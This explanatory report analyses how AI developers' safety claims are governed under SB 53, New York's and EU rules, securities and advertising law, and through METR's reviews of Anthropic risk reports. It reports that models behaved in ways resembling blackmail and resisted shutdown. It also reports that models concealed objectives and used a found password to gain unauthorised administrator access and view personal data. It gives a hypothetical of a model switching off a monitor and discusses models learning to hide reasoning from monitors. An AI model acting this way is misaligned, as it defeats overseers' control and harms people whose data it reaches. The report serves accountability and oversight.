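The definition of catastrophic risk limits the ban further. Even very large harm counts only if it comes from one of three things: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control. The definition excludes bias and self-harm. On a plain reading, it also excludes a model's help to a human hacker who directs every step.

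Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 53 minutes. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the law has no rule for counting violations, so a company that repeats one misleading sentence in a system card, a launch post and an interview may have committed one violation or three.

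The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller developers, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, is dated 5 February 2026. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

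OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models that reach its "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. GPT-5.3-Codex reached that threshold. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work for long periods without human direction. The company admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify it.

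If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI could have broken SB 53 both by not following its own framework and by misleading people about whether it had. The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so a sincere misreading of the framework might excuse what OpenAI told the public but not the missing safeguards. A court would first have to decide what the ambiguous passage required.

If the safety report's clarification materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days. If it only explained the framework, OpenAI didn't need to do anything more. In either case, someone who had read only the framework could reasonably have expected safeguards that a reader of the safety report would not.

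OpenAI's defence also depends on GPT-5.3-Codex having lacked long-range autonomy. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This doesn't contradict the defence, because the card also describes users steering the model while it works, and a long task under supervision isn't the same as autonomy. But the two descriptions are similar enough that an official would need OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy and the evidence that the model didn't meet it.

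As of early December 2026, California's Attorney General does not appear to have sued over the complaint or brought any other public case under SB 53. The lack of a lawsuit doesn't clear OpenAI, since officials may investigate privately or decide that a penalty of this size isn't worth suing over. Fortune reported that the company could face millions of dollars in penalties, which would require several violations.

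### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments she signed in March 2026 bring it into line with California's law. In the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, the definitions, the ban on misleading statements, the good-faith exception and the redaction rules match California's almost word for word. A developer can therefore reuse most of its Californian documents. The main differences give New York's officials more power:

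| Matter | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" each topic |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred |
| Summaries of internal risk on a schedule other than every three months | The company chooses a reasonable schedule | The regulator must agree to it |
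| Passing those summaries to the Attorney General | No express provision | The regulator must consider it |
| New rules | The regulator may accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports | The regulator may consider extra reporting or publication duties |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The regulator is the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and large developers will share its costs. They must also file a disclosure statement with it before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A company that fails to file or to correct false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. But the statement covers details such as owners and contact information, so this penalty will do little to keep safety claims accurate. Only the Attorney General can bring a case over those claims,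 as in California, and the Act creates no right for members of the public to sue.

One cross-reference in New York's Act looks like a drafting error. The Act exempts reports on internal use made "pursuant to" section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to send summaries of the risks from internal use is in section 1422. California puts that duty in the same section as its framework and transparency rules, so New York's drafters may have moved it to a separate section without updating the reference. Officials will probably treat the summaries as confidential anyway, though a journalist's lawyer could dispute that.

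Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that adds an audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later. The penalties match those in New York's law.

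### Attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one and a court can strike one down.

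Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state laws. A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would suspend them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them but, in return, would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

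Neither draft had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard. SB 53 remains in force for now, but federal law overrides it if the two conflict. A federal statute with weaker reporting duties could therefore leave California's officials with less information than they receive today.

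California is considering stricter rules. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is backing a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better. Lawmakers also want independent safety auditors inside the leading companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Either proposal could change substantially before a vote.

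### The European Union's private reports

Companies that reject the EU's voluntary code of practice, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

A company that follows the code sends its Model Report to the European AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. If it is acting in good faith, it may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. If SpaceXAI had sent officials an interim report when it launched Grok 4.5, the six-day delay of the model's card would not in itself have breached the code. SB 53 makes no such allowance and requires a large developer to publish its summaries by launch day.

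Besides the test results described earlier, the Model Report includes any reports from independent outside evaluators. The code normally requires such evaluators for models that pose systemic risk. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Californian law is weaker, since a developer only has to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved and can comply even if none were.

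The code also covers more incidents. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning about it, even if nobody is hurt.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. Even when the company has to publish a summary, it can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards. A European customer may therefore learn more from the transparency report that California requires than from anything the EU makes the company publish.

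The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, but they have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

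A company can be fined for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The word "incomplete" covers omissions even when every sentence is accurate. But the provision concerns information given to the Commission, most clearly in answer to a formal request. It doesn't make a misleading launch post an offence, though SB 53 can and European consumer law might.

### Whether anyone must compare the accounts

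These laws give officials access to both the private and public accounts of the same model, but none clearly requires officials to compare them.

| Place | Private account | Public account | Duty to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Framework, transparency report, any public statement | None. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports |
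| New York, from 2027 | The same | The same | None. The office must also review incident reports and consider passing reports and summaries to the Attorney General |
| European Union | Model Report, answers to formal requests | Any published summary, system card, launch post | None in general. The Commission may request documents and test the model itself |

Suppose Model M's company tells the Office of Emergency Services in an April summary that the model switched off a monitor in 4 of 200 runs while working for the company's engineers. In May, the company writes in its transparency report, "We have found no sign that Model M evades oversight." Unless the company can explain the difference, the public statement is false. But the emergency officials who have the summary don't have to read the transparency report, and the Attorney General's lawyers, who could sue over that report, may never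 see the summary. SB 53 expressly allows officials to share incident reports and employees' reports with other parts of government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

Anthropic's speed-up estimate might have allowed such a comparison. A summary of risks from internal use would be a natural place to tell California that the company's central estimate was just below 2. The public read only "not yet by a factor of 2". It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic gave California the estimate, and even if it did, nobody at the office was required to notice the difference.

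Comparing the documents would take little time. If ten companies each sent four summaries a year, an official would have 40 to read alongside the companies' public reports. Understanding them would be harder, since a short summary may omit the version or configuration needed to tell whether two results conflict. The AI Office can judge this more easily because its Model Reports contain the full results, but it also has far more material to read.

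Analysts disagree about how much checking SB 53 allows. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes a system that trusts companies to manage risks and "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) finds "no systematic way to verify compliance" and predicts that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The second description fits the statute better. It gives officials documents to start from and protects employees who report violations, but it doesn't require any official to audit a company or test a model. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

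### Whether the ban teaches companies to keep quiet

Some critics worry that a ban on misleading statements will make companies less open about danger. A company that might have to defend every remark about catastrophe in court has a reason to avoid the subject. The risk would be greatest when an honest warning contradicts what most people believe, since it may sound unreasonable until it proves correct.

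The good-faith exception answers much of this. A researcher who warns that Model M might help terrorists, and can point to test results that support the worry, is protected even if the worry proves wrong. The ban covers exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance, but someone who has looked at the evidence takes much less legal risk by saying "We have not tested long conversations" than by saying "Model M is safe". The small penalty also weakens the incentive to stay silent. If an executive thinks a frank remark has one chance in a thousand of costing the company the full $1 million, the expected penalty is $1,000. Legal costs and bad publicity could matter more than the penalty, and a cautious lawyer may still advise silence.

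A large developer in California can't avoid the ban on misleading statements by publishing no framework or no summary of its risk assessments, because those omissions carry the same maximum penalty as a misleading statement. But it can keep each document short. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practices, so they can still leave out anything beyond the minimum.

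Much of the most useful information about frontier models has come from optional disclosures. SB 53 did not clearly require Anthropic to let METR compare two versions of its risk report and publish the result. The law also doesn't expressly require a company to correct an old statement that it has since found to be wrong, although repeating the statement would no longer be in good faith. Anthropic disclosed its eleven months of unfiltered contractor conversations after SB 53 took effect, which suggests that the ban doesn't stop every company from making such disclosures. But Anthropic had supported the bill, so its behaviour is weak evidence about companies that opposed it.

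Vague promises are a more serious problem than silence. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because it holds developers to their safety commitments while the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. But developers write those commitments themselves. If Model M's company promises to block each new trick within two days, it breaks the law whenever a fix takes three, whereas it may never break the law if it promises only to respond "as appropriate". A lawyer who wants to avoid penalties will prefer the vaguer wording, and the ambiguity in OpenAI's framework has already given that company a defence.

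The duty to justify material changes offers some protection, because a company that replaces "two days" with "as appropriate" must publicly explain why. It doesn't help if the framework was vague from the start. New York requires developers to describe safety measures "in detail", so its officials have a basis for objecting to a vague framework, and they can write rules that specify how much detail they expect. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

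## What developers tell investors and customers

One misleading statement about a catastrophic risk can cost a developer at most $1 million under SB 53, but the same statement in share offering documents could cost a thousand times as much. Although American securities and advertising laws don't mention AI, they apply to many statements that SB 53 doesn't cover, such as an exaggerated accuracy figure.

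### Why a prospectus is full of dangers

A company writes a sales page to win customers, so it leads with benefits. US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require its prospectus to also discuss the material factors that make its shares risky.

A developer selling shares to the public has a financial reason to disclose more safety risks in its S-1 registration statement than the minimum required. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a false statement or omission in the S-1 without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Suppose a company sells $5 billion of shares, and the price falls by a fifth when an undisclosed safety problem becomes public. Buyers could claim up to $1 billion, though the company could reduce this by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

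Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they checked the company's claims with reasonable care. Unlike the officials who receive filings under SB 53, they could lose their own money if they don't compare the company's documents.

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. Anthropic's would take nearly five hours to read. SEC rules require a summary of no more than two pages when a risk section exceeds 15 pages, so many investors will probably base their decisions on the summary.

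### Half-truths and silence

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered whether investors could sue over silence alone. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, and a United Nations agency had adopted a limit on sulphur in shipping fuel that threatened demand for the oil. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit with investors. In 2018 it announced a drop in its storage business, and its shares fell by about 41%.

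The court ruled unanimously that silence alone doesn't breach Rule 10b-5(b), a general ban on misleading statements in connection with share trading, but a half-truth does. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake. It would be a pure omission if he said nothing to his parents, but a half-truth if he told them he had dessert.

The S-1 faces a stricter rule, because Section 11 also covers required facts that a company left out. The table applies both rules to invented statements about Model M, assuming the missing fact is material.

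| Statement | In the S-1 | In a launch post that investors rely on |
|---|---|---|
| False: "Nobody has ever got past our filter," when a tester has | Company liable, even for an honest mistake | Company liable if it knew or was reckless |
| Half-truth: "Our filter stopped every attack we tried," when testers sent only single messages | Company liable, even for an honest mistake | Company liable if it knew or was reckless |
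| Silence about long conversations | Company liable if the rules required it to disclose the gap | Company not liable |

A warning can also be a half-truth. Facebook told investors that someone might misuse its users' data when a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had already done so. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over that wording. The Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal the next year without deciding the question.

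The tense of a risk disclosure matters, as one sentence in Anthropic's S-1 shows. The company acknowledged past failures when it wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented," as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). But in the same sentence, it described another problem only as a future possibility, writing that safeguards "may fail to operate as intended". Anthropic had already disclosed in August that its biological-weapons filters had been missing from contractor conversations for eleven months. A court deciding whether the sentence misled anyone would consider the rest of the filing and what investors could already have known.

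### Offers that must match the filing

SEC Rule 433 comes closest to requiring consistency. After filing its S-1, a company may send investors other written offers, which the SEC calls free writing prospectuses. These can include information that isn't in the S-1, but they must not conflict with it. An offer that does may be illegal, and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

Suppose Model M's maker warns in its S-1 that attackers have got past its filter, then emails investors a brochure that calls the filter "unbeatable". The brochure breaks Rule 433, which bars only statements that conflict with the S-1. A brochure that reported "no harmful answers in 300 attempts" but left out the 1% upper bound would not conflict with an S-1 that included both, though investors might still sue over it as a half-truth. Rule 433 probably doesn't apply to a launch post that calls the filter "unbeatable"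 to customers, because the post isn't an offer of shares. A separate SEC rule protects the ordinary factual information that a company regularly gives its customers.

Companies can say even less before they file publicly. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 under Rule 135, which permits little beyond the basic facts of a planned sale. The company said it had not set a price or number of shares, and that the notice was not an offer.

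### Anthropic's warnings to investors and to everyone else

Anthropic's leaders had warned about catastrophic risk for years before they had to describe it to investors. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) notes that most headlines left out Hubinger's caveat that the risk from current models is low.

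In the S-1, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by others that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is a serious warning, but an investor reading it wouldn't learn that the concerned people include the chief executive and the head of alignment science, or how likely they think a catastrophe is.

State of AI had predicted that the lawyers would recast the risk of extinction as regulatory, reputational and liability risks. This was only partly right. Anthropic named the existential risk directly, but often ended such passages with the effect on its business. For example, if safety measures fall behind the models, the result could be "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

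Amodei's estimate of the risk from AI may have caused confusion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes it as a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, but a future could go "really, really badly" with most people still alive. Amodei has also argued against treating the risk as a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the danger depends on what developers and governments do.

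The S-1 is franker about model misbehaviour than most launch posts. Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down, as Mills reports. It also warned that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

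Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

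*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, could have left an engineer more worried. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can stick to its assigned goal and still pursue it dangerously. But an investor who read only the reassurance might think the fault lay entirely with the test set-up.

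The accounts differ most on slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that became necessary. By September Amodei (2026) was calling for a slowdown, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

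In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing to investors as a commitment to host outside evaluators inside the company, with everything else dependent on the whole industry acting together. Mowshowitz also identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves its own successors, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

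These positions are consistent, since Amodei's essay proposed regulation for the whole industry. Whether they mislead depends on who a reader thinks "we" refers to. Someone who thinks Amodei meant Anthropic will expect the company to slow down, while a shareholder will expect it to keep competing until a law or an agreement makes every developer slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, compares the essay with Anthropic's talk of a $30 trillion market and notes that the company calling for a slowdown was ahead of its competitors.

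Shareholders can't be sure that Anthropic will keep racing. According to Mowshowitz, a special share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, so outside investors probably couldn't stop them if they decided to slow down while competitors did not.

### Extreme or played down

Mills called these "the wildest IPO risk factors in history". Mowshowitz, reading the same filing, thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Both have a point, because they used different standards. Anthropic's prospectus is extraordinary compared with those of other companies but mild compared with Hubinger's post.

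Risk warnings to investors are mild partly because a prospectus is meant to help people judge whether they will lose money. Shareholders can't protect a portfolio against human extinction, and less extreme outcomes matter more to the share price. One serious accident could bring lawsuits that no insurer would cover, as Anthropic warned. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

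Still, the executives' estimates could matter to an investor. If a company's leaders think its product has a one-in-four chance of contributing to something terrible, they may one day stop selling it, or a government may stop them. The estimates are public, but an investor who reads only the prospectus will get a weaker impression of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

Anthropic lists its openness about danger among its business risks. In its IPO filing, the company warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

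Other developers' filings are harder to compare. SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, so its 38 pages of risks don't show how seriously it takes AI. Google's parent company and Meta went public long ago and now describe their risks in annual reports. Meta has warned investors in those reports that AI might not improve its products or profits, but customers would not learn this from its launch posts. OpenAI has lawyers working on a stock market listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), so it will face the same choices about wording.

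### What an advertisement must live up to

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices in trade, which covers what a company tells its customers.

The FTC looks first at the overall impression an advertisement leaves on a reasonable customer. A half-truth can therefore be deceptive, and a correction in small print usually doesn't fix a misleading headline. California made a similar argument about the name of Tesla's "Autopilot". The claim "In testing, Model M gave no harmful answers about weapons" could be deceptive if customers take it to cover products built on the developer interface, where the filter is off.

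The company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before it makes the claim. If its advertisement mentions tests, those tests must be at least as strong as the advertisement implies. A test in which 300 single messages produced no harmful answers would support "no harmful answers in 300 tries", but not "almost impossible to misuse".

Regulators have applied these principles, or similar ones in state and securities law, to several sellers of AI products. Most of the cases settled before a court ruled on the allegations.

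| Company and year | Claim | What the authorities alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, 2025 | Its detector spots AI-written text with 98% accuracy | 53% accuracy on general text | FTC order to stop making unsupported claims; no fine |
| Evolv, 2024 | Its scanner finds weapons and ignores harmless items | It missed a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing; a more sensitive setting gave 50% false alarms | FTC order; some schools could cancel their contracts |
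| Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Its summaries of patients' records contain fewer than one severe error per 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | Settlement with Texas; no fine |
| Delphia, 2024 | It uses clients' data in an AI system that picks investments | It had no such system | $225,000 penalty to the SEC |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It is the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It couldn't support the claim | $175,000 penalty to the SEC |
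| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its voice AI removes the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | SEC order; no fine |
| Nate, 2025 | Its shopping app completes purchases automatically | Almost none of them; workers overseas did the job | SEC and criminal charges against its founder |

Part of Workado's problem, according to the FTC, was that it advertised its detector for all kinds of writing but built it on a model trained to classify academic text. The detector was 53% accurate, little better than a coin toss, on the writing that most customers would give it.

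Pieces sold its software to hospitals, at least four of them in Texas, and claimed that fewer than one in 100,000 of its summaries contained a severe error. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to be 95% confident in that claim, and someone competent would have to check them against the patients' records. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and Texas published no error rate of its own. Under the settlement, Pieces must explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises. With that information, hospitals could have judged the original claim themselves.

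The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so the absence of fines in these cases doesn't mean the agency thought them trivial. A company that breaks an FTC order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. That is a real threat to a small firm like Workado, but a frontier developer might worry more about the bad publicity.

### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer law, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The same source expected the FTC to make top executives testify.

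If that description is accurate, the FTC's lawyers will have both the incident records and the advertisements and could compare them, which SB 53 doesn't require anyone in California to do. They could check, for instance, whether a company advertised a safeguard in the same week its engineers recorded it failing. The investigation doesn't establish that either company did anything wrong, and the FTC has not published any accusation against either.

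Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and that the product had given information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

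On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs accept the companies' warnings rather than accusing them of hiding the danger. They argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that company leaders have predicted disaster and that, "unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong".

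The plaintiffs quote leaders of four of the companies and a research paper from the fifth, Google. They cite Amodei's 25%, Elon Musk's "civilization destruction", and a 2015 remark by Sam Altman that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". They also quote Anthropic's amended S-1 of 10 November, which contained its announcement about accelerated research and repeated its warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that warning to protect itself from its investors, and someone else used it in a lawsuit 17 days after it first appeared in the S-1 of 26 October.

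The non-profits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek court orders but not damages. Plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves, so the non-profits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. It is harder to persuade a judge that developing a dangerous technology is unlawful in itself. The plaintiffs argue that it creates a public nuisance, and object to five practices, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

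By mid-November, no defendant in the case had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Even if the non-profits lose, lawyers at other companies will have noticed how they used the executives' words. A frank warning in a prospectus makes it harder for shareholders to sue but easier for everyone else. Softening only one version of the warning wouldn't protect the company, because both sets of plaintiffs could use the inconsistency.

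Promises to slow down carry a similar danger. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. A lawyer who has read both complaints has good reason to keep any statement about the pace of development vague.

### Which claims a court can test

All the companies in the table of cases made claims about things someone could check, such as an error rate or whether people were secretly doing the machine's work. These laws do much less about assurances like "Safety is at the heart of everything we do". Courts generally treat such phrases as puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Workado would have difficulty defending its claim of 98% accuracy that way, but "industry-leading accuracy" might have counted as puffery.

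In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a registration statement such as an S-1 isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. "We believe Model M is safe" implies that someone looked into the question. If nobody did, or if the safety team advised the opposite, investors could sue over the sentence even though it begins with "we believe".

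A single statement can mix claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't. After Florida's September request, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. Investigators could check the claim of a pause against records of computer use. It is less clear which models counted as "most capable". By November people were using GPT-6.2 Astra, which is compatible with the statement if OpenAI had finished training that model before the pause, or meant only models it had not released. Nobody can test whether OpenAI has the "additional safeguards" until it specifies which ones it means.

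Like SB 53, this gives companies an incentive to replace numbers with adjectives. Large customers can counter it by asking for the number in the contract. A hospital could require Model M's maker to promise that version 2.3, with its filter on, gives harmful answers to fewer than 2% of dangerous requests in a named test, and to report any change of version or filter. If the promise turns out to be false, the hospital can sue for breach of contract without proving that an advertisement misled it. People who sign up for the app can't negotiate such a promise, because they have to accept the company's standard terms.

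## Reviewers and employees who can compare the versions

A hospital can write a safety figure into its contract, but it can rarely see the records behind that figure. Outside reviewers and employees who can compare a developer's private account with its public ones are much better placed to notice a mismatch. But the developer usually decides what the reviewers see, and it pays the employees.

### One review from start to finish

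In the summer of 2025, Anthropic assessed whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by other employees and one by METR.

Anthropic chose the reviewer, and no law required it to have one. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models.

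On 20 August a small METR team received the full draft and a copy showing the cuts Anthropic planned to make. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly hide an ability covered by the safety framework. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare the two accounts. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, whom METR could contact privately. By the time it published the review, METR had managed only one interview, in which it found no substantial inconsistency.

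METR's written questions led Anthropic to find a mistake. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring software checks it for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic answered on the checklist that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

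Both documents went through several drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems by then. The public got a better report, but the final count doesn't show how many faults the company's own checks had missed.

METR also assessed what kind of material Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether secrecy was worth the loss to the public, and whether the redactions affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, and Anthropic had marked each one in place. One mattered to METR's conclusions. It removed an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, which METR couldn't directly verify. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figure but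 recommended summarising what was missing, and the public report now mentions that METR received an estimate. Anthropic's August 2026 report included no such notice about the estimate of "just below 2".

Before publication, Anthropic read METR's review under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but its wording varied. METR described the sabotage risk from the two models as "low" in its summary, and the risk from internal use of Opus 4 as "very low" in its detailed assessment.

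### The missing survey answer

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examines what Anthropic's February report said about the danger that AI might automate research. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The review explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model.

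The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 49% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at zero, so the results would have looked unanimously reassuring even if all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%.

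Eleven employees ticked that box at first, and five gave other answers. Anthropic messaged the five to clarify their answers. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%, but the fifth never answered the question directly. In the risk report, Anthropic summarized these responses by writing that no participant thought Opus 4.6 "meets the threshold as defined".

Anthropic had mentioned the five original answers in the model's system card, so a reader of both public documents could have learned that the agreement wasn't immediate. The missing answer came out only in Anthropic's correspondence with METR. METR suggested more accurate wording: one participant had not directly answered, and the other fifteen had put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

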